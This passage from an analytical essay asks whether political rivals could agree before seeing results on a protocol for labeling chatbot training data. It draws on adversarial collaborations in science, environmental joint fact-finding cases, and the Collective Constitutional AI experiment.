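Buchanan and Tullock list the conditions that must all hold before a self-interested person will back a rule designed to serve a partisan interest. The person must be able to predict which issues will come up, predict the result on at least one of them under the rule that is best in general, dislike that result, and know of another rule that would produce a better result. Buchanan and Tullock concede that all this is often possible. But the advantage must also outweigh the person's losses on other issues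 under the partisan rule, which they thought would take near omniscience to work out, and everyone else must be willing to accept the rule. Language models make the calculation much easier, since simulating a thousand questions is almost as easy as simulating ten. The rival must still consent, however, so simulation is more likely to lead to no protocol than to a biased one.

Suppose both sides in the bargaining model see the same simulation, which predicts the direction of the lean correctly with probability q. The predicted loser expects 4 × (1 − q) − 2 × q, or 4 − 6q, and refuses to sign if q is above two thirds, so the simulation doesn't have to be very accurate to prevent an agreement. If the protocol uses a language model as its grader, the rivals can run the same grader themselves, and q could be close to 1. Human labelers and adjudicators are harder to predict, and so is the effect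 of training on their labels, but the rivals only need to predict the overall direction.

Secret simulations make agreement even harder. If the left already knows the result, it will sign only when the result favors the left. The right, if it doesn't know the result, should then treat the left's willingness to sign as bad news and refuse. Even a suspicion that one side has run a simulation could stop the deal.

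However, the rivals need a veil only if the lean is larger than the value of a trusted chatbot. If x were +0.5 or −0.5, the loser would still gain 0.5 and would have no reason to leave, even if it knew x in advance. The rivals could therefore run simulations together and revise the protocol until the predicted lean was small enough for both. In a 2024 interview with the careers organization 80,000 Hours, Shulman recommends something similar for much more dangerous systems, such as AI that could serve as police or soldiers. He wants people to explore the effects of different principles together and then approve the principles, ideally by a large supermajority.

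Joint simulation seems a reasonable way to decide how a chatbot should present the arguments for and against voter ID laws. It is much less suitable for deciding whether the laws lower turnout. If the evidence favors one side, an accurate chatbot will disappoint the other, and rivals who kept revising the rules until nobody was disappointed would be settling a factual question by bargaining. They would do better to agree on standards of evidence before checking which answer those standards support, but that is hard when both sides have already read the studies.

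### Hidden questions, exit costs and bundles

The rivals could try to restore some of their ignorance by keeping the questions secret. Finnveden points out that researchers can test AI methods on held-out questions, which they keep out of the training data. In a labeling protocol, a third party could draw the questions from an agreed range and reveal them only after both sides had signed. An organization then couldn't check the particular answers it cared about, but it could still estimate the overall lean, because 500 voter ID questions of its own would give roughly the same average.

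Questions about the future would be more effective. Finnveden suggests training AI forecasters only on material from before a certain date and testing them on later events. Rivals could similarly agree that a chatbot must report what certain planned studies find about turnout in the next election. No simulation can reveal what those studies will find. But both organizations would still have expectations, and if each expected the findings to support its position, they would sign because both were optimistic, which would cause trouble later.

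A penalty for quitting works even if both sides know x, as long as they have already signed. Each organization could put down a deposit that it would lose if it repudiated the protocol. But much of what an advocacy group can lose is its standing with its members, and that standing might well improve if the group repudiated a chatbot that gave unwelcome answers.

A better reason to stay is the prospect of doing better next time. Shulman says democracies avoid coups in roughly this way. Factions expect to do better by following the rules than by breaking them, partly because the losers of an election don't expect terrible treatment. His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, adds that losers also expect a chance to win back power. In the bargaining model, a loser at −2 that expects to gain 1 from each later version of the chatbot would break even after two more versions. This works only if each new version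 could lean either way, regardless of how the last one leaned. If the lean persists, the loser loses another 2 with each version and should leave as soon as it realizes this.

Covering many issues in one agreement spreads the risk in a similar way. If the same stakes are split equally among 25 issues, each leaning by 3/25 toward one side or the other, and the leans are independent, each side still expects to gain 1 overall. But its chance of ending up below 0 falls from 50% to about 5%, because it would have to lose at least 17 of the 25 issues.

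The assumption that results on different issues are independent is doubtful. If the underlying language model pushes the answers on all 25 issues in the same direction, the bundle is as risky as a single issue. Different issues divide people differently, which helps somewhat. Many Democrats favor photo ID, for example, so they could win on that issue and lose on gun control. A national organization that holds all of a party's positions would get less of this protection, since it would face the same opponents on nearly every issue. A bundle also brings in more organizations, each of which can hold out for a better deal.

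### How rival scientists accept a result

Scientists with opposing theories sometimes commit to a shared test, called an adversarial collaboration. According to *Bioethics and the value of disagreement*, the rivals identify exactly where they disagree, agree on what evidence would resolve the dispute, work together to gather it, and jointly publish the results, whichever side the results favor.

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who pioneered the method, had learned early on that people can agree to a test and still reject its result. In *Adversarial Collaboration*, a lecture for the website Edge, he recalls disagreeing with his wife, the psychologist Anne Treisman, about the role of attention in an effect they were studying. He would design an experiment and get her to agree that the result he expected would contradict her theory. The experiment would produce that result, and within minutes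 she would find a plausible way to reconcile it with her theory. When she eventually designed a test of his theory and the result went against him, he did the same.

Kahneman thinks both of them were sincere. Before an experiment, it is hard to think of the extra assumption that would reconcile a theory with a result it doesn't predict, so people provisionally concede that the test is fair. Once they know the result, they can work backward from it and find the assumption much more easily. He therefore expects adversaries to go back on their commitments in good faith. An organization that backed out of a labeling protocol might likewise sincerely believe it had only just noticed the flaw in rule 5.

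In the procedure that Kahneman developed, participants accept in advance that the first study will be inconclusive, and each side may then propose another experiment. A labeling protocol could similarly schedule a second round in which each organization adds questions of its own. This would give the losing side an alternative to leaving, but the rules would have to limit what it could add, or it could use the second round to undo the first.

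For *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025) contacted 87 people involved in 18 adversarial collaborations, and 29 people from 13 projects answered. About 34% reported that they or their adversary had changed their beliefs, 24% reported no change, and 41% gave more complicated answers. Nobody said the results had supported the opponent's view more than their own, and five complained that their adversary hadn't changed enough. Still, 27 of the 29 said they would do it again, though nine were hesitant. Most reported little or no conflict. They recommended a neutral arbiter whom both sides trust and a written agreement before the project starts. One said the participants had agreed to go ahead with the paper whichever model the data supported.

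The low rate of changed minds may not be a serious problem for a labeling protocol, because the signatories can keep their views on voter ID laws as long as they don't walk out. These scientists mostly kept to the agreement and published together. But the survey can't measure how often collaborators do so, because nobody who had abandoned a collaboration replied. Isch and colleagues identified one project whose members gave up on a joint paper and published separately, and they think other failures probably never became public.

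The survey also gives some direct support for settling methods in advance. Arbiters could see what each team would have done without its adversaries, and they reported that the teams would have made very different choices and reached confident, contradictory results. Working together led to more careful methods and more restrained conclusions, often that both sides were partly right.

*Are conservatives more rigid thinkers?* (Dolan, 2025) reports on a collaboration on a politically charged question, in which researchers with opposing views designed a test they all considered fair. They found that conservatives and ideological extremists were less likely to update their beliefs given new evidence, but the effects were very small. Both sides can accept a result like this fairly easily, so it doesn't test their agreement much.

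*Students' motives for restricting academic freedom* describes a higher-stakes collaboration. Two proponents expected that students who supported restrictions on academic speech were mainly discriminating against conservative viewpoints. Two critics expected the students to care more about professional standards and preventing harm. Working with a referee, both sides registered their predictions in advance. The proponents also registered 20% as a problematic level of support for restrictions, a benchmark the joint paper calls "somewhat arbitrary". The rivals could agree on how to measure support, but only one side set the threshold for calling it a problem. Rivals writing a labeling protocol would probably have the same difficulty whenever a factual rule contained a value judgment.

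Clear results don't guarantee a clear verdict either. COGITATE, a collaboration on consciousness, tested a theory developed by the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi against a rival theory supported by Stanislas Dehaene. Labs with no commitment to either theory collected the data. COGITATE's *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* appeared in Nature in April 2025, after seven years of work. An article in Nautilus describes the results that went against each theory as the most interesting. *The Consciousness of Neuroscience*, written after the first results, instead compares how the two theories did, saying that Tononi's may not have won, but its competitor "certainly did worse". The Nautilus article also argues that a field can make progress even if the adversaries never change their minds, because other scientists may change theirs.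 Seven years would be far too long for a chatbot's developer, who may release several models in one year.

Scientists also have more freedom to cooperate than most political negotiators. Kahneman spent six or seven years writing a paper on expert intuition with Gary Klein, a psychologist whose colleagues largely rejected Kahneman's work. Both men's "tribes" objected to the collaboration, but the two could ignore them. The head of an advocacy group answers to a board and donors who can end the negotiation.

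## Joint fact-finding in environmental disputes

The mine managers, herders' representatives and campaigners who negotiate environmental disputes have less freedom than scientists because they answer to other people. They often disagree about things that research could settle, such as whether a mine has polluted a river. In joint fact-finding, they agree on who will do the research and how, then commission it together. Their experience is probably the best available evidence on the first premise, that rivals can agree on a protocol before they know the results.

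### How the procedure works

*Joint Fact-Finding* is a guide by the Compliance Advisor Ombudsman (CAO), which handles complaints about projects backed by the World Bank Group's private-sector arms. In one example, a community accuses a mining company of polluting a river, and the company replies that the laboratory results on its website show no pollution. More results from the same laboratory won't help, because the community doesn't trust experts whom the company chose and paid.

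A mediator first meets both parties to find out whether they are willing to work together and to help them set ground rules, such as who may talk to the press. In a dispute between a mining company and a village, the mediator may also arrange training for the villagers, because the company usually employs people who understand hydrology and the village usually doesn't.

The parties then write the questions. "Is the river polluted?" is too vague to test. They have to decide which pollutants to look for, where and in which seasons to sample, and what to compare the results with. The comparison could decide the outcome. If the river contains a lot of natural arsenic, comparing it with the legal limit will make the mine look guilty, while comparing it with water upstream will clear it.

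Next, the parties agree on what qualifications the experts need, write their instructions and select them. In one confidential CAO case, about noise from a company's operations, the parties let one of them choose the expert because they thought it would be easier. Neither party was satisfied with the expert's objectivity or the quality of the work. They started again, proposed several candidates and picked a team together. The company paid, on the condition that the process was transparent and the experts stayed independent, and the parties went on to reach an agreement. Joint selection may therefore matter more than who pays, although one case can't establish this.

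Before the study begins, the parties also decide whether the findings will bind them or be open to appeal, how many drafts they will review, and what will stay confidential. During the study, the experts share data with the parties and give them a preliminary report to comment on. Afterward, the experts explain their findings, the mediator helps the parties list what is still uncertain, and the parties present the results to the people they represent.

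These reviews make joint fact-finding less strict than a negotiated labeling protocol. The parties can see draft results and ask for corrections, whereas the freeze would stop rivals from revising the rules once labeling had started. Agreeing to a study is easier when you will see the drafts, so a successful case doesn't show that the parties would have kept to rules they couldn't revise.

Shared results don't guarantee an agreement. The MIT Science Impact Collaborative, which helped develop the method, writes in its summary *Joint Fact-Finding* that parties who use the same data will still interpret it differently and hold different values. The group claims only that the parties can build a common understanding of the situation.

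### When each side hires its own experts

More often, each side hires experts who support its case, and a judge, jury or government agency chooses between them. Adler (2002), in *Science, Politics, and Problem Solving*, gives the example of a lawsuit from Woburn, Massachusetts. Two wells that supplied the city's homes closed in 1979 because of chemical contamination and a suspected cluster of cancer cases. In 1982, 33 plaintiffs sued the companies W.R. Grace and Beatrice Foods. Half were children with leukemia or the estates of children who had died.

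The judge divided the trial into three stages. The jury would first decide whether the companies' chemicals had reached the wells, then whether they had caused the illnesses, and finally how much the companies owed. The plaintiffs hired 15 expert witnesses and the defendants hired 28. The first stage alone took 78 days and cost the defendants more than $10 million. The jury cleared Beatrice but found that Grace's chemicals had reached the wells. The judge then granted Grace a new trial on the first stage. Grace settled for $8 million before any jury had considered whether the chemicals caused leukemia, and $4.8 million of the settlement went to lawyers' fees and expenses.

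Peter Adler is a mediator arguing for mediation, so he had reason to pick an expensive lawsuit that ended badly. Still, Woburn had 43 experts, and none of them had the job of working out what evidence both sides would accept. Adler, Barrett and colleagues describe this as common in *Managing Scientific and Technical Information in Environmental Cases*, a handbook that draws on the experience of more than a hundred people. They write that "warring experts" gather much of the information in environmental disputes, often with a lawsuit in mind, and that key disagreements stay unresolved surprisingly often.

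Tests of chatbots for political bias already resemble this somewhat, since developers and their critics have not agreed to accept each other's results.

### A copper mine in Mongolia

Nomadic herders near Oyu Tolgoi, a copper and gold mine in Mongolia, feared that the mine would damage their pasture and affect their water. CAO received two complaints. Between 2013 and 2017 it mediated among the herders, the local government and the mine, and the three parties agreed to a joint study for each complaint.

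For both studies, the parties negotiated the experts' instructions and then chose the experts together. In the first study, the experts assessed the mine's effects on two rivers and a spring. In the second, more ambitious study, the experts mapped how the herders' livelihoods had changed over the previous decade and tried to determine which changes the mine had caused. This was difficult because a herder's income also depends on things like the weather, and either side could have blamed whichever cause suited it. The experts also assessed whether the mine's compensation programs were adequate, which is partly a question of values.

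The parties signed final agreements on both complaints in May 2017. CAO reports that the studies greatly helped them narrow their disagreements. CAO convened the process, so its account is weak evidence that the studies were decisive. The case is better evidence that two very unequal parties can agree on experts and instructions when a lot of money depends on the answer.

Neither party could have ended the matter by walking away. When a party leaves a CAO mediation, or the talks fail, the case passes to CAO's compliance staff, who examine whether the World Bank Group's own institutions followed their policies. In the bargaining model, this review changes what each side gets without an agreement, and a company that depends on international lenders would presumably prefer to avoid the review.

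### Nuclear power

In 2006 and 2007 the Keystone Center, a Colorado nonprofit that mediates policy disputes, brought together 27 people to establish the facts about nuclear power. They included managers from power companies, a director of the Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI, the industry's trade group), and staff of the Natural Resources Defense Council and the National Wildlife Federation. The group also included state regulators, consumer advocates and two former members of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which oversees reactor safety.

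All 27 participants in the Keystone Center's *Nuclear Power Joint Fact-Finding* (2007) endorsed its findings, but they did not have to agree on whether to build more reactors. They picked the questions they considered most important to an informed debate, such as what new plants would cost and how quickly the industry could expand. They consulted outside experts and did some of the analysis themselves. Their endorsement meant that they "generally support" the findings as a package, and they gave it as individuals, not on behalf of their organizations.

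The finding about cost was probably the most useful. The group agreed that the most recent construction experience was the best guide to future costs, and then varied the assumptions in its own spreadsheet. In the low case, a kilowatt-hour would cost 4.6 cents for capital, 1.3 for fuel and 2.4 for operation and maintenance, or 8.3 cents in total. In the high case, the figures were 6.2, 1.7 and 3.2, or 11.1 cents. The group reported 8 to 11 cents as a reasonable range, significantly more than many estimates by reactor vendors and governments. So the industry participants accepted a rule about evidence and then endorsed an estimate that they very probably disliked.

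The group agreed that preventing a billion tonnes of carbon emissions a year would require the nuclear industry to return immediately to its fastest historical growth, that of 1981 to 1990, and keep it up for 50 years. Participants disagreed about how much growth to expect, and the report includes both views. Some thought the industry could get a substantial part of the way there, while others thought nuclear capacity would hardly grow and might shrink.

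Everyone in the group also agreed that American plants were safer than before the Three Mile Island accident of 1979. They disagreed about whether the commission's method could show that the plants met its safety goal, and about whether every plant had a strong enough safety culture.

Outsiders read the report selectively. NEI's *The Keystone Report on Nuclear Energy* (2007) announced a consensus that plants were safer, that climate policies would improve nuclear power's relative economics, and that there were safe options for managing used fuel. Grist, an environmental magazine, used the report to argue that nuclear power had limited potential as a climate solution. It quoted a Reuters headline that nuclear power couldn't curb global warming, and complained that the Reuters article was still too kind to the industry. The growth calculation shows only how fast the industry would have to build,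 so it doesn't establish whether nuclear power can curb global warming.

The Keystone report's cost range lasted better. A later paper, which the Federation of American Scientists lists under Thomas Cochran's name, calls the report "perhaps the best and certainly the most current" economic analysis of new American nuclear plants. Cochran ran the nuclear program at the Natural Resources Defense Council and sat on Keystone's steering committee, so he was hardly an independent judge. But supporters of joint fact-finding hope for roughly this result, in which people who help produce a number go on using it.

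Nine of the eleven organizations that paid for the inquiry were power companies, a reactor manufacturer or NEI, so a skeptic could reasonably suspect its findings on safety. The cost estimate is more credible because it went against the funders' interests.

Keystone's inquiry was an easier test than a labeling protocol would be. Its findings weren't binding, and a participant who disliked a finding could have the disagreement recorded or rely on the word "generally". An advocacy group that signed a labeling protocol would commit itself to thousands of scores it hadn't seen.

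### Pesticides on Kauai

A joint fact-finding panel on the Hawaiian island of Kauai lost a third of its members before it finished. Several companies grow genetically modified seed crops there, and many residents worried about the pesticides the companies used. In 2013 the county council passed a law that required the companies to disclose their pesticide use and observe buffer zones around heavily sprayed areas. The companies sued, and a federal judge overturned the law in 2014. According to the Hawaii Department of Agriculture's *HDOA Statement on the Final Report of the Joint Fact Finding Group* (2016), the law had also provided for a joint fact-finding group, and the department and the mayor's office went ahead with one anyway. They hired Adler to run it.

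Under the plan described in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Kauai, state form group to study pesticides, GMO*, interviews and discussions would first identify the questions, and the parties would select at least nine members of the study group. The nine they chose included managers from the seed companies Dow AgroSciences and DuPont Pioneer, an organic farmer, two doctors and an entomologist. The main question, quoted in Giarman's *Kaua‘i’s Pesticide Debate* (2016), was whether pesticide use on genetically modified crops was associated with "detectable and measurable" effects on health or the environment.

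The panel started work in January 2015. A year later Roy Yamakawa, a retired administrator of the University of Hawaii's agricultural college, resigned. Kauai Eclectic (2016), an opinionated local blog, published an email in which Adler said Yamakawa had "differences of opinion on the methods" for completing the work.

The panel's draft report, released in March 2016, found no statistically significant evidence that the seed companies' pesticides had harmed people or the environment, but serious gaps in the data had hampered the analysis. The panel still recommended buffer zones and mandatory disclosure, two of the main measures in the overturned law. Civil Beat's *Hawaii Seed Industry Slams Pesticide Report's Unsubstantiated Fears* (2016) quotes Scott Enright, the head of the state's agriculture department, on the panel's logic: "They haven't demonstrated that there is a problem but they're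 trying to fix it."

Both seed company managers resigned in April. According to Civil Beat's *Seed Industry Reps Quit Kauai Pesticide Fact-Finding Group* (2016), the Dow manager wrote to Adler that the group had failed to remain "fact based" and had let members' opinions outweigh countless studies. The DuPont manager called the process biased and its agenda unscientific. But eighteen environmental organizations signed comments that called the draft "excellent".

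The final report came out in May with the same recommendations and some information that was new to the public. Four companies farming a total of 1,841 acres had sprayed an estimated 36,240 pounds of restricted pesticides in 20 months. Civil Beat's *Pesticides in Hawaii* (2016) reports that the seed companies' trade group was satisfied that the panel could identify no effects on health or the environment. A program director at the Hawaii Center for Food Safety, which also praised the study, said there was "no doubt" that pesticides were harming the community's health, although the panel had not found that they were.

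Adler and his deputy wrote that some people who had originally considered the panel's composition reasonable objected only when the results went against them. Kahneman noticed a similar tendency in himself and his wife, and it is probably part of the explanation. But Yamakawa left over methods two months before the draft came out, so some of the doubts predated the published results. The Hawaii Department of Agriculture says most of the panel's members had supported the overturned law. If so, the panel's failure to find harm is more believable, since it disappointed the majority, but the recommendations are less persuasive, because most members had wanted something like them from the start.

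The panel's main question was whether there were detectable effects. The rivals also hadn't settled what to conclude, or who had the burden of proof, if the data were too poor to detect any. Suppose a district normally has 10 cases of some disease over a given period. Chance alone will produce anything from 7 to 13 cases nearly three quarters of the time, so a pesticide that caused three additional cases would be almost impossible to spot. The seed companies could treat the lack of evidence as reassuring and their opponents could treat it as a reason for caution, without either side contradicting the data.

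Rule 5 of the draft voter ID protocol has a similar weakness. It requires answers to mention studies that found no effect, but "found no effect" could mean either that a large study ruled out all but a tiny change in turnout or that a study was too small to detect a large one. Supporters and opponents of ID laws would prefer different wordings, so they would need to agree on one before the freeze.

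A 2018 Hawaii law requires users of restricted pesticides to report to the state every year and observe a 100-foot buffer zone around schools during school hours, according to the Hawaii Office of the Governor's *Hawaii becomes first in nation to enact law banning pesticides containing chlorpyrifos* (2018). The panel had recommended similar rules, but campaigners had been asking for them since before it existed, so it is unclear whether the panel helped the law pass.

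### What the larger studies measured

Three cases are too few to show how often joint fact-finding works. Several researchers have studied larger numbers of environmental disputes, but they mostly looked at broader groups of procedures that may not have included it.

*The Quality of Stakeholder-Based Decisions* (Beierle 2000) covers the most cases. Beierle and other researchers screened over 1,800 case studies and kept 239 in which members of the public had taken part in an American environmental decision since 1970. They scored each case on more than 100 attributes, usually as low, medium or high, and disregarded scores that were little better than guesses. Most of the cases had evidence that the decision was better than the alternatives or that the participants had contributed information, analysis or ideas. Processes that aimed for consensus scored higher on quality than other processes.

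This offers some reassurance to anyone who fears, as the Environmental Protection Agency's science advisers did in 1999, that bargaining leads to bad science. But only 23% of the cases involved negotiation or mediation. Another 56% were advisory committees, and 21% were public meetings and hearings, which mostly just exchanged information. Joint fact-finding wasn't a category. Over 80% of the cases concerned a single site or geographic feature, such as a contaminated property or a park. Cases that sought consensus may also have scored higher because organizers are more likely to try for consensus when the parties already get along.

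In Beierle's study, pairs of researchers scored the same case studies, compared their scores and clarified the instructions until they consistently agreed two thirds of the time, an accepted standard for this kind of research. A reward model trained on labels with that much disagreement would learn a good deal of noise. The researchers also had a common template and no stake in the answers, whereas labelers from rival organizations would have a stake.

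Emerson, Orr and colleagues (2009), in *Environmental Conflict Resolution*, studied 52 American cases that ended between 2005 and 2007, all involving a mediator or other neutral third party. After each case, the participants and the mediator filled in questionnaires, and the researchers tested which conditions were associated with reaching an agreement, with a better agreement and with improved working relationships. Effective engagement among the participants contributed to all three, as did good information, either directly or by improving engagement.

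Their measure of good information comes fairly close to joint fact-finding. Participants rated whether they had worked to identify what they needed to know, and whether everyone had access to the information, understood it, and accepted it as valid. However, the same people also rated the outcome, and they gave both sets of ratings after the process was over. Participants who were happy with a deal may well have remembered the information as better than it seemed at the time.

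Participants and mediators mostly agreed on how far the parties had got toward an agreement (a correlation of 0.67), but much less on the quality of the agreement (0.19 to 0.26). A mediator's opinion that a deal was good is therefore weak evidence that the participants thought so too. This matters because mediators wrote much of the literature on joint fact-finding.

Emerson and colleagues also report that earlier studies found agreement in 61% to 93% of environmental cases, depending on who reported and when. These rates are hard to interpret without knowing how many disputes would have settled without mediation. Suppose that 80 of 100 mediated disputes end in agreement. Mediation added 40 agreements if 40 of the disputes would have settled anyway, but only 5 if 75 would have.

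Mediators also try to choose promising cases. CAO suggests asking, for example, whether the parties can find independent experts they both trust, have enough money, and are willing to deal with differences in power and expertise. The more often the answer is yes, the more likely the process is to succeed. This is sensible for a mediator, but a high success rate among disputes chosen this way doesn't carry over to disputes in general. A national fight between two organizations that distrust each other's experts would get few yes answers.

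Research on negotiated rulemaking does have a comparison group. In negotiated rulemaking, a government agency invites representatives of the affected interests to draft a regulation by consensus, then publishes the draft for public comment. This resembles writing a labeling protocol more than most environmental mediation does, because it produces a rule for many future cases. In 1997 the legal scholar Cary Coglianese compared negotiated regulations with ordinary ones and concluded that negotiation neither saved much time nor prevented lawsuits. Philip Harter, a lawyer who had helped develop the procedure, replied in 2000 that Coglianese had measured the time wrongly and had treated minor legal challenges like serious ones.

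Coglianese and Harter disagree partly about what should count as a failure. If a regulation ends up in court over a detail that the committee never discussed, Coglianese counts a lawsuit, while Harter emphasizes that the negotiated part survived. Coglianese's count is probably more relevant to a labeling protocol, since the public would hear that somebody had repudiated the chatbot and might never learn which rule caused the dispute. As Beierle points out, though, Coglianese studied speed and conflict rather than the quality of the decisions. A slow, contested regulation could still be a better one.

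Only one work in this record is about joint fact-finding itself, a 2000 working paper by the mediator Scott McCreary and colleagues that Adler used in his comparison of ways to handle disputed science. McCreary and colleagues reflect on ten years of their own practice, under the subtitle "Ten Years of Success". They are well placed to describe how the procedure works and what it requires, but much less well placed to say how often it fails, and a review of this kind has no comparison group.

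The evidence for joint fact-finding comes mostly from individual cases and practitioners' judgment. It suggests that opponents can often agree on questions, experts and methods when a mediator thinks the dispute is suitable. It doesn't give a success rate that anyone could sensibly apply to political rivals negotiating how to train an AI reward model.

### From environmental disputes to labeling

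Some of the techniques would transfer easily. Two organizations drawing up a list of voter ID studies could jointly choose a few political scientists to assess the methods, as the herders and the mine chose their experts. The noise case suggests that neither organization should choose the scientists alone, even to save time.

Keystone's way of recording disagreement would be even more useful. Its participants stated what they agreed on and then described the competing views on the rest. Rivals could write such a text for each factual issue in a protocol, and labelers could check whether a chatbot's answer was consistent with it. An answer would fail if it presented a disputed forecast as settled or an agreed finding as controversial. This would give labelers a clearer standard than a list of studies, which they would have to interpret themselves.

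The Kauai panel needed about 15 months and $175,000 to deal with one main question on one island. At that price, panels on 25 political issues would cost about $4.4 million, which a large AI developer could easily afford. The delay would be more of a problem, even if all the panels worked at the same time, because developers release new models so often.

The number of people affected is a bigger difference. The Mongolian studies concerned herders in one district, and the parties kept in close touch with the wider community while the experts worked. A herder who doubted the findings could ask someone involved. Tens of millions of Americans on each side of the voter ID debate would never meet a negotiator. Even on Kauai, a small island, campaigners and companies publicly drew opposite conclusions from the same report.

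Participants in a joint study can also read its findings before deciding whether to endorse them. The 27 people at Keystone could argue over the wording of each finding, and the wording stayed the same after they endorsed it. The seed company managers on Kauai knew which conclusions they were rejecting. The signatories of a labeling protocol would approve only rules, and a chatbot would then write millions of answers that none of them had read. An organization might discover an answer it hated months after signing, when a journalist asked about it.

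Environmental disputes often come with pressure to settle. A company may face a lawsuit, a permit deadline or nervous lenders, and a community may have no better way to get clean water or compensation. Rivals negotiating a labeling protocol currently face no such pressure. If the talks fail, the developer trains its next model under its own rules, and the rival organizations can go on criticizing the results, which does them little harm and may even help them raise money. A government or a large customer could change this by requiring a negotiated protocol, but the rivals would first fight over whether to impose that requirement. Keystone shows that people sometimes do this work without a deadline, although its participants were not committing their organizations to anything.

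The timing of the evidence also matters. The herders and the mine could not look up how much the mine had changed the herders' livelihoods, but both sides of the voter ID debate already know which existing studies help them.

Joint fact-finding can settle only the factual part of a dispute. Adler and other mediators consulted more than 100 people with experience of environmental conflicts and found that science was central to some conflicts. In others it was irrelevant, or a distraction from what the parties disagreed about. Adler also distinguishes technical problems, on which people who study them tend to converge, from problems about values, on which they tend to diverge. He puts the abortion debate in a third group, "wicked" problems, where people can't even agree on what the problem is. Voter ID may belong there too, since one side thinks the problem is fraud and the other thinks it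 is access to voting.

A jointly accepted estimate of the effect on turnout could therefore leave both organizations as opposed as before. That would prevent agreement on whether to pass an ID law, but not on a labeling protocol, because the rivals would need to agree only on what the chatbot should report as fact and which questions the facts don't settle. Civil Beat reported that when the Kauai draft came out, Enright and the seed companies both welcomed the lack of statistically significant evidence of harm and criticized the panel's call for stricter regulation.

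## Experiments in writing rules for AI across political divides

The parties at Keystone and in Mongolia agreed on how to study a question. A labeling protocol would also need rules for questions that no study can answer, such as whether voters should have to show ID. Since 2023, several research teams have asked members of the public to help write rules for chatbots. Participants agreed on a lot, though partly because the researchers' procedures filtered out the subjects that divided them.

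### Three ways to serve people who disagree

Most of this work belongs to pluralistic alignment, research on training AI to serve people with different values instead of one averaged set of preferences. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) distinguishes three forms. A model with Overton pluralism gives all the reasonable answers to a question. (The Overton window is the range of views a society considers acceptable.) A steerable model faithfully adopts a particular perspective when asked. A model with distributional pluralism gives each answer in the same proportion as a given population does.

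On the value question about voter ID, the first model would present the cases for and against ID laws. The second would argue for them to one user and against them to another. The third, if it matched Pew's survey, would favor photo ID in about 83 conversations out of 100. Each user of the third model would normally see only one of its answers, however balanced they were overall.

Rivals who wanted a shared chatbot would need to negotiate even with steering. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) describes personalized reward models and methods for aligning a model with a particular group, so each organization could in principle have its own reward model. But a chatbot still needs a default for users who haven't chosen a perspective, and its answer about turnout shouldn't depend on who is asking. The rivals would therefore mostly negotiate about Overton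 pluralism, and they would have to decide which views count as reasonable.

Overton pluralism, in which a model presents the range of views on a question, looks technically manageable. Ordinary training may already encourage some of this, because longer answers tend to include a few perspectives. An earlier system combined a general model with models of particular communities and needed another model to summarize their views. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) instead uses RLHF to teach a single model, even a small one, to present the range directly.

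### A constitution from a thousand Americans

In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research group, asked the public to help write a constitution for a chatbot. Here a constitution is a list of principles, such as "Choose the response that is most respectful", that a language model uses to label pairs of answers.

*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with 1,002 American adults. The researchers balanced the sample by age, gender, income and geography, but not by party, and screened out people unfamiliar with generative AI. Participants used a version of Polis, a website where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements. After 30 votes, they could add their own statements. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers then removed duplicates, nonsense, offensive statements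 and requests that a constitution couldn't fulfill, such as having the AI report crimes. This left 275 statements.

The next step was to group participants who had voted alike, which produced two opinion groups. The paper gives their sizes as 708 and 386, which add up to more than 1,002, so it must have counted participants in two different ways. The groups reflect how people voted on rules for AI and needn't correspond to Democrats and Republicans.

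To choose the principles, the researchers calculated each statement's "group-aware consensus" by multiplying the estimated rates of agreement in the two groups. If 90% of one group and 85% of the other agree, the score is 0.9 × 0.85, or about 0.77. If nobody in one group agrees, the score is 0, however small that group is. This method is an example of bridging, which ranks items by the approval they get from people who usually disagree, rather than by total approval.

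Anthropic's existing constitution contained 95 distinct ideas, so the researchers went down their ranking until they also had 95. This set the cut-off score at 0.723, which was therefore not based on how much agreement a rule should have. The median score was 0.70, so fewer than half of the statements were included.

Political positions would have trouble passing this filter. With Pew's figures for Republicans and Democrats, a photo ID requirement would score 0.95 × 0.71, or 0.67, and miss the cut-off even though large majorities of both parties support it. If the groups were supporters and opponents of photo ID, the requirement would score 0.

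The filter removed the most political statements. It rejected one that the AI should put the common good ahead of individual rights and another that it should put individual liberty ahead of collective welfare, because neither had enough support in both groups. A statement against training AI on the principles of diversity, equity and inclusion failed because too few people agreed with it overall.

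The statements about the common good and individual liberty were among 21 examples that the researchers wrote to start the voting. They marked eight as potentially controversial, including statements about supporting democracy, protecting offensive speech and prioritizing marginalized communities. Only one of the eight, about conspiracy theories, closely matches any of the 75 principles in the finished constitution.

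Many of the remaining principles are hard to disagree with. Three of them say the model should choose the response that "has the most good qualities", is "most acceptable", or is "most worthwhile". Two people could vote for all three and still want the model to give opposite answers about voter ID.

Some of the agreement was real, though. Counting the statements that later failed, the shares of voters who agreed and disagreed were at least 75 percentage points apart on half of the 275 statements. Participants also wanted the AI to give balanced information reflecting all sides of a situation, a principle with no close match in Anthropic's constitution. Negotiators could probably start there. Huang and colleagues suggest that public participation "could potentially transcend partisan divides", but they can't show this because they didn't break down the votes by demographic group.

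### What the public constitution changed

The researchers trained one model on the public constitution and another on Anthropic's, keeping everything else the same. The two constitutions shared roughly half of their concepts. The models did about equally well on tests of knowledge and mathematics, but the public model showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test. Disability was among the categories with relatively large improvements, and the public constitution includes a principle about people with disabilities.

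On a test based on opinion surveys, the public constitution didn't measurably shift the model toward the left or the right. However, the public model's answers were 2 to 3 percentage points less close to the views of every political group, from very conservative to very liberal. Huang and colleagues think this is because the model declined to give an opinion more often.

On some factual questions, the public model answered more directly than the other model. Asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained the evidence that the landings were real, while the other model replied that it had no view on controversial claims. A negotiated protocol would aim for a similar combination of direct answers to factual questions and restraint on value questions. But the researchers wrote some of their prompts to bring out differences between the models, so a few good examples don't show how the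 public model usually behaves. Its answer on climate change was also rather muddled, first declining to judge whether climate change is real and then reporting an overwhelming scientific consensus that it is.

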